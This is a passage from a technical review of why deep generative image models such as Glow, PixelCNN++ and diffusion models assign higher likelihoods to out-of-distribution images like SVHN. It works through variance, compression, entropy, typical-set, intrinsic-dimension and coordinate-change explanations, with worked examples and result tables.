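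Kamkari and colleagues mainly object that diffusion models usually give their own samples lower likelihoods than either test images or OOD images. Karczewski and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Ordinary samples from their two CIFAR-10 models averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 bits per dimension, whereas real CIFAR-10 photographs have scored about 3 under other diffusion models. A shared tendency to assign higher likelihood to simple images does not explain why generated photographs would get lower likelihoods than real ones of the same kind.

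Kamkari and colleagues leave open why generated images get low likelihoods. One untested possibility is that generation leaves noise in the images that is too faint to see but lowers the likelihood contribution from the lowest noise levels. On ImageNet, however, Sehwag and colleagues found that a flow gave diffusion samples slightly higher likelihoods than real photographs. Leftover noise should have lowered those likelihoods, unless rounding the pixel values had already removed it.

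## The view that simple images score high under any good density model

Simple images may score high because they vary less and are easier to predict. On this view, any model that fits its training data well will give them high likelihoods, whatever its architecture. One reason to think so is that PNG file sizes closely tracked the likelihoods that Karczewski and colleagues' diffusion model gave to portraits, even though a PNG encoder is not trained on photographs. Researchers have measured simplicity by pixel variance, compressed file size, amount of plain background, and entropy.

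### Smaller variance around a similar mean

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the variance version in the same paper that reported the paradox. They worked out when a second dataset, q, should receive a higher average log-likelihood than the training distribution, p. Near a chosen image x₀, the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic:

log p_θ(x) ≈ log p_θ(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here p_θ is the model's density, g is the gradient of its logarithm at x₀, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-likelihood curves. Now average this over each dataset and subtract. The constant term cancels. If both datasets have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the gradient term averages to zero, which leaves

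E_q[log p_θ] − E_p[log p_θ] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p)}

where Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the density peaks at the mean, the curvature is negative, and a dataset that stays closer to the peak scores higher on average.

They evaluated this for a Glow with additive coupling, which still ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10. Its volume term is constant, so the curvature comes only from the latent-density term. They kept the variances of individual pixel values, dropped the covariances between them, and got an advantage for SVHN of

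½ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

for latents with variance 1. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. The α's depend on the trained weights, but their squares cannot be negative, so SVHN should win whatever the weights are.

That would explain why averaging five Glow models did not help and why the gap persisted throughout training. It would also explain the asymmetry, because the sign of the gap depends on the variances of the two datasets, not on which one the model was trained on. Of the datasets compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, which fits an ImageNet model's high scores on SVHN. In a test of this explanation, pulling pixel values towards mid-grey to reduce the variance raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

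Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude, and it relies on strong assumptions. The expansion is reliable only near x₀, and real photographs are far from the average image. The means of CIFAR-10 and SVHN agree only roughly, differing by up to almost 38 brightness levels. The derivation also ignores how the shifts in the coupling layers depend on the image, which effectively makes the flow a linear map. Osada and colleagues object that the derivation treats the latent-density and volume terms as similar across datasets when they differ considerably.

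Dropping the covariances is the most serious simplification. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, point out that one dataset can have the same mean as another and a smaller variance in every dimension without lying inside the region the other occupies. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and a smaller variance, but the two do not overlap.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels to SVHN. This raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The variance formula predicts almost no change in likelihood, but Glow's likelihoods for SVHN dropped below those for CIFAR-10. The variance of single pixels therefore cannot explain the paradox. The greying check does not show otherwise, since pulling all pixels towards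 grey also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels.

### A Gaussian fitted to pairs of pixels

The idea works better with the covariances put back, as a small example without a neural network shows. In this example, two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances 1.9 and 0.1. This change of variables rotates the axes without stretching them. If the pixel pairs are Gaussian, a Gaussian with these variances fits them perfectly.

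Now score smoother pairs, whose sum has variance 1.0 and whose difference has variance 0.02. The expansion is exact here because the log-density of a Gaussian really is quadratic. The smoother pairs gain

½ (1 − 1.0/1.9) + ½ (1 − 0.02/0.1) = 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 nats

on average. The variance of the difference fell by only 0.08 and that of the sum by 0.90, yet the difference contributes more of the gain. What counts is the change relative to the variance in the training data, and neighbouring pixels rarely differ much. Fine detail thus has a disproportionate influence even in a model with no layers or scales.

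The average log-densities, in nats per pair, are as follows when each kind of data takes a turn as the training set.

| Gaussian fitted to | Rough pairs | Smooth pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rough pairs (1.9 and 0.1) | −2.01 | −1.37 |
| Smooth pairs (1.0 and 0.02) | −3.33 | −0.88 |

With the roles swapped, the rough pairs score 2.45 nats below the smooth ones. The smooth pairs score higher in both cases, as smooth images did in the toy model of pixel differences, even though each Gaussian fits its own data perfectly.

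The effect of noise is also more realistic in this example. Adding independent noise with variance 0.12 to each smooth pixel is enough to remove the advantage under the rough model. The variance of a single pixel rises only from 0.51 to 0.63, still far below the 1.0 of the rough data, but the variance of the difference rises sevenfold.

Real images do not always behave as in the example. Just and Ghosal fitted a Gaussian to CIFAR-10 with a full covariance matrix, which includes the correlation between every pair of pixel values. This model gave an average log-likelihood of 5,060 to CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 to SVHN images, and separated the two datasets perfectly. A Gaussian fitted to FashionMNIST also ranked MNIST lower than FashionMNIST, with an AUROC of 0.865.

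These results contradict the claim that any density model fitted to CIFAR-10 will assign higher likelihood to SVHN. In a Gaussian, a loss that large requires the squared deviations of SVHN images to average well over a hundred times the training variance across all directions. SVHN must therefore vary much more than CIFAR-10 in at least some directions, so its distribution cannot lie inside CIFAR-10's.

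A defender could reply that the Gaussian is not a good density model. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as in Just and Ghosal's plots, its score on CIFAR-10 works out to about 4.6 bits per dimension, worse than Glow's 3.35. A Gaussian also has to predict each pixel with the same variance in every image, whereas a flow can lower the variance where an image is flat. But this reply weakens the view, because it makes the preference for SVHN depend on the kind of model.

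### Compressed files and plain backgrounds

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, by Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, measures an image's simplicity by how much a lossless compressor can shrink it. A compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L), so the compressor is a kind of density model that was not fitted to CIFAR-10.

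Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, then scored twelve datasets with each. Single-colour images scored highest, followed by Omniglot, MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, and random noise scored lowest. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78. Single-colour images and noise have extreme compressed sizes and likelihoods, so they probably make these correlations stronger than they would be among ordinary photographs.

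In a controlled experiment, the pixels of random-noise images were averaged in blocks of increasing size, and the results were enlarged to the original dimensions. The likelihood rose steadily with block size. None of the images showed an object, so their subject cannot explain the increase. But averaging also pulls pixel values towards mid-grey, so contrast fell as smoothness increased.

They also tried file size alone as a detection score. The next table compares the AUROC of PNG file size with that of the likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. For file size, an AUROC below 0.5 means that the OOD images tend to make smaller files.

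| OOD images | Glow likelihood | File size alone |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, Glow does hardly better than PNG file size, despite training on 50,000 photographs. The two scores differ on portraits and traffic signs, which tend to make smaller files than CIFAR-10 images but receive lower likelihoods. Part of this difference comes from using training images for the in-distribution scores, since even held-out CIFAR-10 images produced an AUROC of 0.564 against them. The rest suggests that Glow's likelihood contains something specific to CIFAR-10, or at least that PNG size is an imperfect measure of the kind of simplicity that raises Glow's likelihood.

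*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Ren, Liu and colleagues, attributes the high likelihood of out-of-distribution images to their backgrounds. It treats an image as a background part x_B and a part x_S that shows the subject. If the two are independent, the likelihood is p(x_B) · p(x_S), and a large, easily predicted background can outweigh an unfamiliar subject.

"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" plots how much each pixel contributes to the log-likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, which is a sum over pixels. Background pixels dominated the total for both clothing and digits. The likelihood also had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of pixels that were exactly zero. Zero pixels are black, and MNIST images are mostly black.

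Ren and colleagues showed that a simple overall statistic can dominate the likelihood in DNA as well as in images. They trained a model on sequences from known bacteria, and its likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. Unknown bacteria still tended to get lower likelihoods than known ones, but the separation was weak, with an AUROC of 0.626.

The background account is convincing for white digits on black, but harder to apply to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where there is no blank background to count and a subject is seldom independent of its surroundings. It seems best to treat a plain background as one way of being simple. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) also suggests this. When a density model trained on CIFAR images ranked them together with MNIST digits, the top images were mostly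 digits but included a few extremely simple CIFAR images.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give the most general version of the view. The entropy H(q) of a distribution is the average of −log q(x) over its own samples, so it is high for varied, unpredictable data. For any model density p_θ,

log p_θ(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x)/p_θ(x)]

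Averaging over images from q turns this into

E_q[log p_θ] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p_θ)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model fits q and is never negative. The same identity holds for the training distribution p. OOD images therefore score higher on average whenever

H(q) + KL(q‖p_θ) < H(p) + KL(p‖p_θ)

A model can fit OOD images much worse than its training images and still assign them higher likelihood, provided their entropy is low enough. In the pixel-pair example, the rough data have an entropy of 2.01 nats and the smooth data 0.88. When the rough model scores smooth pairs, the poor fit adds 0.49 nats to their average negative log-likelihood, for a total of 1.37, which is still below the 2.01 for rough pairs. When the smooth model scores rough pairs, the poor fit adds 1.32 nats to an entropy that is already higher, so the reversal occurs only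 with the rough model.

The two sets of log-likelihoods could overlap heavily even if their averages differ, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often an OOD image scores higher than an in-distribution one. Let μ be the average log-likelihood advantage of the OOD images and σ² the sum of the variances of the two sets. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random OOD image has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution image with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For an image made of 1,536 independent pixel pairs, μ would be 978 nats and σ about 42, so smooth images would score higher at least 99.8% of the time.

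If the parts are independent, μ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while σ grows only with its square root. A small advantage per pixel can therefore produce an almost complete reversal over a whole image. This agrees with *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, which attributes the rarity of the effect in tabular data partly to its lower dimensionality.

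Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is very hard to estimate in high dimensions. The first reports of the paradox include enough figures for a rough estimate. If the Glows trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 were perfect, the entropies would equal their averages on their own test images, 2.06 and 3.46 bits per dimension, which differ by 1.41 before rounding. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.39 on SVHN, so its poor fit would add only 0.33, leaving the familiar gap of 1.07 between its averages on the two datasets. Real models are imperfect, so both entropies are probably lower than this and the poor fit probably adds more.

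Entropy also clarifies the noise experiments. The lower bound that Kim and Yoon proved for the average advantage of in-distribution images over noisy OOD images is

(d/2) log(exp(2H(q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(p) − KL(p‖p_θ)

where d is the number of dimensions and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. The first term is a lower limit on the entropy of the noisy images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 brightness levels has an entropy of 3.46 bits per pixel value by itself, so no model of any kind could score such images above that on average. A Glow that averages 3.46 on CIFAR-10 is therefore bound to rank them below CIFAR-10 on average. This is close to the level at which Kim and Yoon found nearly perfect detection. But since the result is guaranteed for every model, it reveals little about why clean SVHN images score so high. The 1.6 levels in Lu and colleagues' test are more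 informative, because entropy alone does not force a reversal there.

### Why unseen images score high at all

These results show which images score high but don't explain why a flexible model gives so much density to images unlike its training data. Defenders of the view answer that this doesn't require any special bias in the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that differences in entropy could make out-of-distribution images score higher than in-distribution ones even if the model were perfect.

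This is true of the pixel pairs, where rough and smooth data overlap and a smooth pair could easily come from the rough distribution, but it is doubtful for photographs. Just and Ghosal trained a classifier with only three hidden units that correctly identified 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images. They also found a flat boundary that completely separates FashionMNIST from MNIST. If the source of CIFAR-10 never produces a house number, a perfect model gives house numbers a density of zero, and KL(q‖p_θ) is infinite however low their entropy is. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this and conclude that imperfect fit may be part of the problem.

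Song and colleagues, whose batch-normalization tests greatly changed the likelihood, blame imperfect fit. They give the example of a one-dimensional Gaussian that peaks at zero, even though zero is highly atypical of the data it was fitted to. The Gaussian is the wrong shape for the data, so fitting it by maximum likelihood puts high density in the gap around zero.

The entropy identity therefore leaves open why KL(q‖p_θ) is so small. On the rough estimate above, a Glow trained only on animals and vehicles needs just 16% more bits for house numbers than a Glow trained on house numbers. Shared local detail would account for that, but that is the inductive-bias explanation, which the entropy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

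Lu and colleagues found that simple images scored high even under models trained without them. They trained new models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images to which a model had given the lowest likelihood, which are the most complex. The new Glow ranked the test images almost exactly as the original had, with a rank correlation of 1.00. When they trained on a single complex image, the correlation with the original ranking was still between 0.84 and 0.89 for Glow, and about 0.95 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

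A perfect model of one image would put all its density on that image, so the entropy of the training data cannot explain this result. The pixel-pair example suggests another explanation. A single image contains about a thousand examples of how a pixel relates to its neighbours, and a model that learned only this relation from a rough image would score smooth images higher. To learn it, the model would have to treat all positions alike, as a network does when it applies the same weights everywhere. If this explanation is right, the result depends on both the image statistics and the network.

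Two further results show how much the ranking depends on the network. An untrained Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained Glow's, while an untrained iGPT's had practically none. A PixelCNN++ trained on the single image produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.13 with the original. It seemed to give higher likelihoods to images that resembled the training image in colour and texture, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to those features.

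## The view that high density can hold almost no probability

A flow trained on images of animals and vehicles can assign its highest densities to images of house numbers without ever generating one, because the probability of generating a kind of image depends on both the density and the volume that such images occupy. In thousands of dimensions, differences in volume can outweigh even very large differences in density.

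### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, where every value is zero. But the square of each value averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre averages 3,072. Nearly every sample therefore lies in a thin shell between 53 and 58 units from the centre, close to a radius of √3,072, or about 55.4.

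The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at the shell, which makes the centre about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as dense. Samples never land there because the region around the centre has too little volume. For example, a thin shell at half the usual radius of samples is 10⁵⁰⁰ times as dense as an equally thin shell at the full radius, but the outer shell has about 10⁹²⁴ times the volume, so it holds 10⁴²⁴ times the probability.

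A distribution's typical set is the region where nearly all its samples fall. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that typical sets explain the likelihood paradox. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on a FashionMNIST model, yet they never saw the model generate one. Images of house numbers could likewise have higher density than photographs but lie outside the model's typical set.

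A black image is only a single point, whereas SVHN contains many thousands of different pictures. The pixel pairs from the entropy argument show that a large and varied set of images can also have high density but almost no probability. The Gaussian fitted to rough pairs gave an image of 1,536 smooth pairs a log-density that was on average 978 nats higher than that of a rough image. To generate an equally smooth image, that Gaussian would have to produce pairs whose differences have a fifth of their usual variance, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁶⁹. So the model practically never generates smooth images, although it gives them higher density and fits its training data perfectly.

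### Testing whether images are typical

A batch of images is typical of a model if its average negative log-likelihood is within some margin ε of the model's entropy, which is the average over the model's own samples. For one image under a standard Gaussian, the condition is

½ · |3,072 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε

so the image has to lie close to the shell. Unlike a minimum likelihood, this test also flags images that score too high.

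Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the entropy from the average score of the training images. To set the threshold ε, they drew 50 random batches of held-out images and took the 99th percentile of their deviations from this estimate. The test flagged at most 5% of in-distribution batches. The table gives the share of OOD batches it flagged. The NotMNIST dataset contains letters in many typefaces.

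| Model and training set | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because individual scores overlap, and batch averages vary less. No batch size helps when the OOD images have the same likelihoods as the familiar ones, as in the last row. The same happened with a Glow trained on CelebA. The average score of CIFAR-10 images was even closer to the training average than the average score of CelebA's own test images, so any margin narrow enough to flag the CIFAR-10 images would also have flagged the CelebA test images.

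Out-of-distribution images are even harder to detect one at a time. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) scored each image by how far its likelihood was above or below the in-distribution median. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it against CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77.

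The log-densities of photographs do not cluster around a single value the way those of Gaussian samples do. Wang and colleagues know of proofs of such clustering only for restricted families of distributions, which do not include natural images in general. Guth and colleagues measured the log-densities of greyscale ImageNet photographs and found a range of more than 46,000 bits. For samples from a Gaussian of the same dimension, the standard deviation of the log-density would be about 65 bits. Because log-density varies so widely among familiar images, an unusually high value is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

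Nalisnick and colleagues also tried flagging images by how far their latents lay from the shell. With the CIFAR-10 Glow, this test flagged only 35% of SVHN batches, even with 25 images per batch. With the FashionMNIST Glow, it flagged no MNIST batches. These results fit Osada and colleagues' finding that the latents of house numbers and photographs lie at about the same distance from the centre. House numbers are therefore not in the dense middle of the latent Gaussian, and the shell is only an analogy for what happens among the images.

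Being on the shell does not make an image typical in every sense, either. Wang and colleagues describe a vector of d latents, with d even, that repeats the two coordinates of a point on a circle of radius √2. Its Euclidean length is exactly √d, so it passes the test, although independent Gaussian draws would never repeat like that.

The model's typical set may also not contain the real images. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) reports that on synthetic data the typical sets of the learned and true distributions often overlap little, even when the model could have learned the true distribution. Image models show signs of the same problem, since most score their own samples below real test images. Nalisnick and colleagues avoided it by estimating the entropy from training images. When they used the model's samples instead, the FashionMNIST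 Glow went from flagging all of the NotMNIST batches of 25 to flagging none. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question the typical-set explanation altogether and attribute the failures to poorly fitted models.

### A thin spike of density

Kamkari and colleagues object that such explanations assume, sometimes tacitly, that the familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. They find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their own explanation is that a trained model can assign almost exactly the right probabilities but badly wrong densities, provided that the region where the densities are wrong has very little volume.

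This view starts from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an image is the dimension of the surface it lies on, roughly the number of independent ways it can vary without leaving that surface. A point on a circle drawn on a sheet of paper has an LID of 1, although the paper has two dimensions.

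Their example models three-dimensional data as a mixture of two Gaussians that are far apart. The in-distribution Gaussian is a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The OOD Gaussian is a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The needle has a small share δ of the probability, and the disc has the rest. The density at the centre of each is its probability divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of its three standard deviations. The table gives the results for σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

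| | Disc (in-distribution) | Needle (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Density at the centre | 62.9 | 635 |
| Volume (probability ÷ density) | 0.0157 | 0.0000157 |

The centre of the needle is ten times as dense as the centre of the disc, but only 1% of samples come from the needle. In general, the needle is denser whenever ε is less than about σδ.

A probability of one in a hundred is not negligible, but the OOD images can have a far smaller probability and still have higher density if their surface has k fewer dimensions than the in-distribution one. The density ratio then becomes about δ · (σ/ε)^k, which grows exponentially with k. If k is 100 and the thin directions are ten times thinner than the wide ones, the OOD images could have a total probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and still have 10⁵⁰ times the density of the in-distribution images.

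By the same arithmetic, a model can almost never generate house numbers and still assign them high likelihood. Lowering their total probability from 1 to one in 10³⁰, without changing how it is distributed among them, would reduce the log-likelihood of each by only 100 bits, while Glow's gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 3,300 bits. Training also does little to remove a spike. Giving 1% of the probability to the needle adds about 0.015 bits to the negative log-likelihood of each training image, which is around 10,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 image.

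This could also explain why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If the model trains on the needle instead and gives the OOD disc 1% of the probability, the density at the disc's centre is only about a hundred-thousandth of that at the needle's centre. To make the disc's centre denser than the needle's, the model would have to give the disc nearly all of the probability, and would then generate mostly OOD data. High density requires much more probability on a higher-dimensional surface than on a lower-dimensional one.

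### How probability grows around an image

Kamkari and colleagues also derive a more general link between LID and probability, which does not depend on the mixture. When the radius of a small ball around an image doubles, the probability that the model gives to the ball doubles if the density follows a line and quadruples if it follows a flat sheet.

The derivation goes through noise. Let ρ_r(x) be the model's density at x after blurring with Gaussian noise of standard deviation e^r. For small noise, an earlier result gives

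log ρ_r(x) ≈ r · (LID − d) + constant

where d is the number of pixel values. In high dimensions, this noise is nearly uniform over a ball of radius e^r · √d, so the probability in that ball is roughly ρ_r(x) times the ball's volume. The logarithm of the volume grows as r · d, which cancels the −d and leaves

log P(ball around x) ≈ r · LID + constant

Each doubling of the radius therefore multiplies the probability by 2 to the power of the LID.

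By itself, the density at a point gives the probability in a surrounding ball only when the ball is very small. In the mixture, a ball with a radius much smaller than 0.001 holds ten times as much probability at the needle's centre as at the disc's. Beyond a radius of about 0.016, the ball at the disc's centre holds more. At a radius of 0.1, it holds 0.49% of the probability, while the ball at the needle's centre holds 0.08%.

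The formula for ρ_r may also explain why images with low LID tend to have high likelihood. Each halving of the noise raises the log-density by d − LID bits, so an image whose LID is 500 lower gains 500 more bits each time. The same rule holds in diffusion models, where each effective dimension lowers the log-likelihood by one bit per doubling of the noise.

### Estimating the dimension from a trained model

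To apply this to images, Kamkari and colleagues need the LID of the model's own density around each image, even one unlike any in the training set.

For a flow, they use the Jacobian of the inverse map from latents to images. Its singular values measure how far the image moves for a small step in the latents along each of d perpendicular directions. Because a flow is invertible, none of these values is exactly zero and the LID is formally 3,072 everywhere, so they count only the singular values above a threshold τ. At the centre of the needle, the values would be 1, 0.001 and 0.001, so any threshold between 0.001 and 1 gives the correct LID of 1.

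The flow's volume term is minus the sum of the logarithms of these same singular values. An image with many tiny singular values has a low estimated LID and tends to have a large volume term, which raises its likelihood. So for flows, the finding that high-likelihood images have low LIDs follows partly from how the two quantities are computed.

Diffusion models need a different method, which Kamkari and colleagues adapted from *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022). When images that lie on a surface are made slightly noisy, their density just off the surface changes much faster towards the surface than along it. The score, which is the gradient of the log-density, therefore points almost straight at the surface. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the score's direction converges to the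 direction of the nearest point on the surface.

The method adds a little noise to an image many times, collects the scores of the noisy copies as the columns of a matrix, and finds the matrix's rank. Around a line in three dimensions, the scores span the two directions perpendicular to the line, so the rank is 2 and the LID is 3 − 2 = 1. The method needs more copies than the image has pixel values. Stanczuk and colleagues recommend four times as many, or 12,288 for a CIFAR-10 image. In practice the scores also have small components along the surface, because the noise is not infinitely small and the network is imperfect, so Kamkari and colleagues again ignore singular values below a threshold.

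No single threshold τ worked well for all of Kamkari and colleagues' datasets, so they calibrated it with local principal component analysis (PCA). This older method estimates the dimension around a training image from the directions in which its nearest neighbours differ from it. It cannot be used on OOD images, which have no neighbours in the training set. They adjusted τ until the model's average LID on 80 training images matched the average from local PCA, then kept τ fixed for all other images.

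The estimates were accurate on artificial data of known dimension. On a two-dimensional lollipop shape with a separate point, both methods estimated a dimension of about 2 for the candy, 1 for the stick and 0 for the point, with errors mainly near the edges. For data in 800 dimensions, the estimates stayed at the true values, between 50 and 200, over a range of thresholds.

Results on images agree with the geometric account. Under a flow trained on CIFAR-10, a random CIFAR-10 image had a higher LID than a random SVHN image about 94% of the time. Under a flow trained on SVHN, the SVHN image had the higher LID only about 1% of the time. MNIST and FashionMNIST followed the same pattern, as did diffusion models. Combining LID with likelihood detects many OOD images that likelihood alone misses. The account is also consistent with the images these models generate, since a low-density region can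 still produce most of the samples if its volume is large enough.

### How far to trust the estimates

Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that the method they adapted for diffusion models gives very different dimension estimates on images than established methods do. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated the dimension of each of the ten MNIST digits and report the highest estimate, 152, for the dataset. Two versions of a nearest-neighbour method gave 13 and 14, local PCA gave 38, and a probabilistic version of PCA gave 706.

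The older methods may be the inaccurate ones. Stanczuk and colleagues made artificial images of blurred blobs with an intrinsic dimension of exactly 100. Their method estimated 98, the nearest-neighbour method 35 to 40, and local PCA only 18. Kamkari and colleagues calibrated their threshold to local PCA, so their LID estimates for images may be far too low in absolute terms. They suggest that detection still works because it depends only on how the estimates rank.

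*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same team, found a different fault. With the settings Stanczuk and colleagues had proposed, the method nearly always returned the full number of dimensions on a new set of artificial data. In one 800-dimensional test, where the true values were 10, 80 and 200, the average error was 715. The follow-up's method estimates the LID from how fast the log-density changes with the noise level, using the formula for ρ_r. It ranked the artificial data correctly, but its values on images depended strongly on the network's architecture.

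The follow-up also illustrates why an image may not have a single LID. The surface of a doughnut has two dimensions up close, but from far away it looks like a circle, which has one. The estimated LID likewise fell from 2 to 1 as the noise increased. In photographs, fine texture may add many dimensions at low noise but none at high noise.

The LID rankings are more reliable than the values. The new method's LIDs had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with PNG file size on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. However, this correlation makes it harder to distinguish the geometric account from the view that simple images score high under any good model, since a low LID may mostly indicate that an image is simple. Kamkari and colleagues also do not measure the probability around OOD images directly, but infer that it is small from the images' density and LID.

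### Why the spike would fall on house numbers

Kamkari and colleagues deliberately placed the mixture's narrow region of high density at the OOD data. A flow trained on images of animals and vehicles has no information about where images of house numbers lie, so a region of tiny volume would be unlikely to cover them by chance. Kamkari and colleagues themselves write that such an overlap might seem "an unbelievable coincidence".

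Kamkari and colleagues call their geometric explanation complementary to one based on local detail. The geometry explains how a good model can give high density to a set of images that it never generates. To explain why that set sometimes includes real OOD images, they draw on Kirichenko and colleagues and Schirrmeister and colleagues, whose explanations imply that a flow gives high density to any image with familiar local detail. Kamkari and colleagues suppose that other models behave similarly, but do not show it for diffusion models.

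A region can plausibly have high density and almost no probability, but this may not require a separate spike on a lower-dimensional surface. The Gaussian fitted to rough pixel pairs has no such spike, and the smooth pairs have as many dimensions as the rough ones. The smooth pairs vary less, which is enough to give them a small volume, a high density and almost no chance of being generated. Low dimension is an extreme case of low variation.

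Low dimension also does not guarantee a high likelihood. Omniglot images have low dimension but score low under the diffusion model trained on FashionMNIST. This is consistent with the geometric account, because an image with few dimensions can still score low if its density is low enough at high noise levels. Predicting the score of such an image requires knowing what the model has learned about the images' larger shapes.

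## Whether high density should mark familiar images at all

A perfect model of animal and vehicle images might also give images of house numbers a high density. In that case, better training could not remove the likelihood paradox, and the mistake was to expect density to mark familiar images. If a perfect model would give house numbers almost no density, then trained models overestimate their density. Which case holds depends largely on whether the source of the training images could ever produce the OOD ones.

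### A change of coordinates can reverse the order

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would be an unreliable guide to anomalies even if we knew the true distribution exactly. An image file is one way of describing a scene. An invertible recoding of the file keeps all the information, so it should not change which scenes count as unusual. But it does change their densities, lowering them where it spreads points apart and raising them where it squeezes points together. A perfect classifier would be unaffected because it can undo the recoding before it classifies.

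For example, the amount of light a pixel represents rises roughly as the square of the brightness value stored in an ordinary image file. Suppose a single pixel's stored value v runs from 0 to 1 with density 0.5 + v, and its light intensity is v². The table gives the average density in a dark range and a bright range.

| | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Light intensities | 0 to 0.04 | 0.64 to 1 |
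| Probability | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Density over stored values | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Density over light intensities | 3.0 | 0.78 |

The pixel is more than twice as likely to fall in the bright range as in the dark one, whether we measure stored values or light intensities. But the bright range has the higher density only when we measure stored values, and with light intensities the dark range does. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate a similar reversal between two points. They also prove that density is the best possible score for detecting uniformly distributed OOD data, but whether data are uniform also depends on the coordinates.

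Le Lan and Dinh show that such recodings can give the data almost any density. Replacing a quantity with its cumulative probability makes its density equal to one everywhere, and a similar map exists in any number of dimensions. In those coordinates, neither low density nor a typicality test can single out any point. One can also choose almost any positive score s(x) and stretch a single coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x), which makes the new density at x equal to s(x). Even if the distribution is fixed in advance, in two or more dimensions some invertible map leaves it unchanged but swaps the densities of two chosen points. Gaussian latents therefore do not guarantee that unusual images land in the tails.

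Their example with pixels needs no recoding. Nearly all of its 15,625 pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a density threshold would flag only the grey ones, because the white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume of colours that the black ones do and so have just as high a density.

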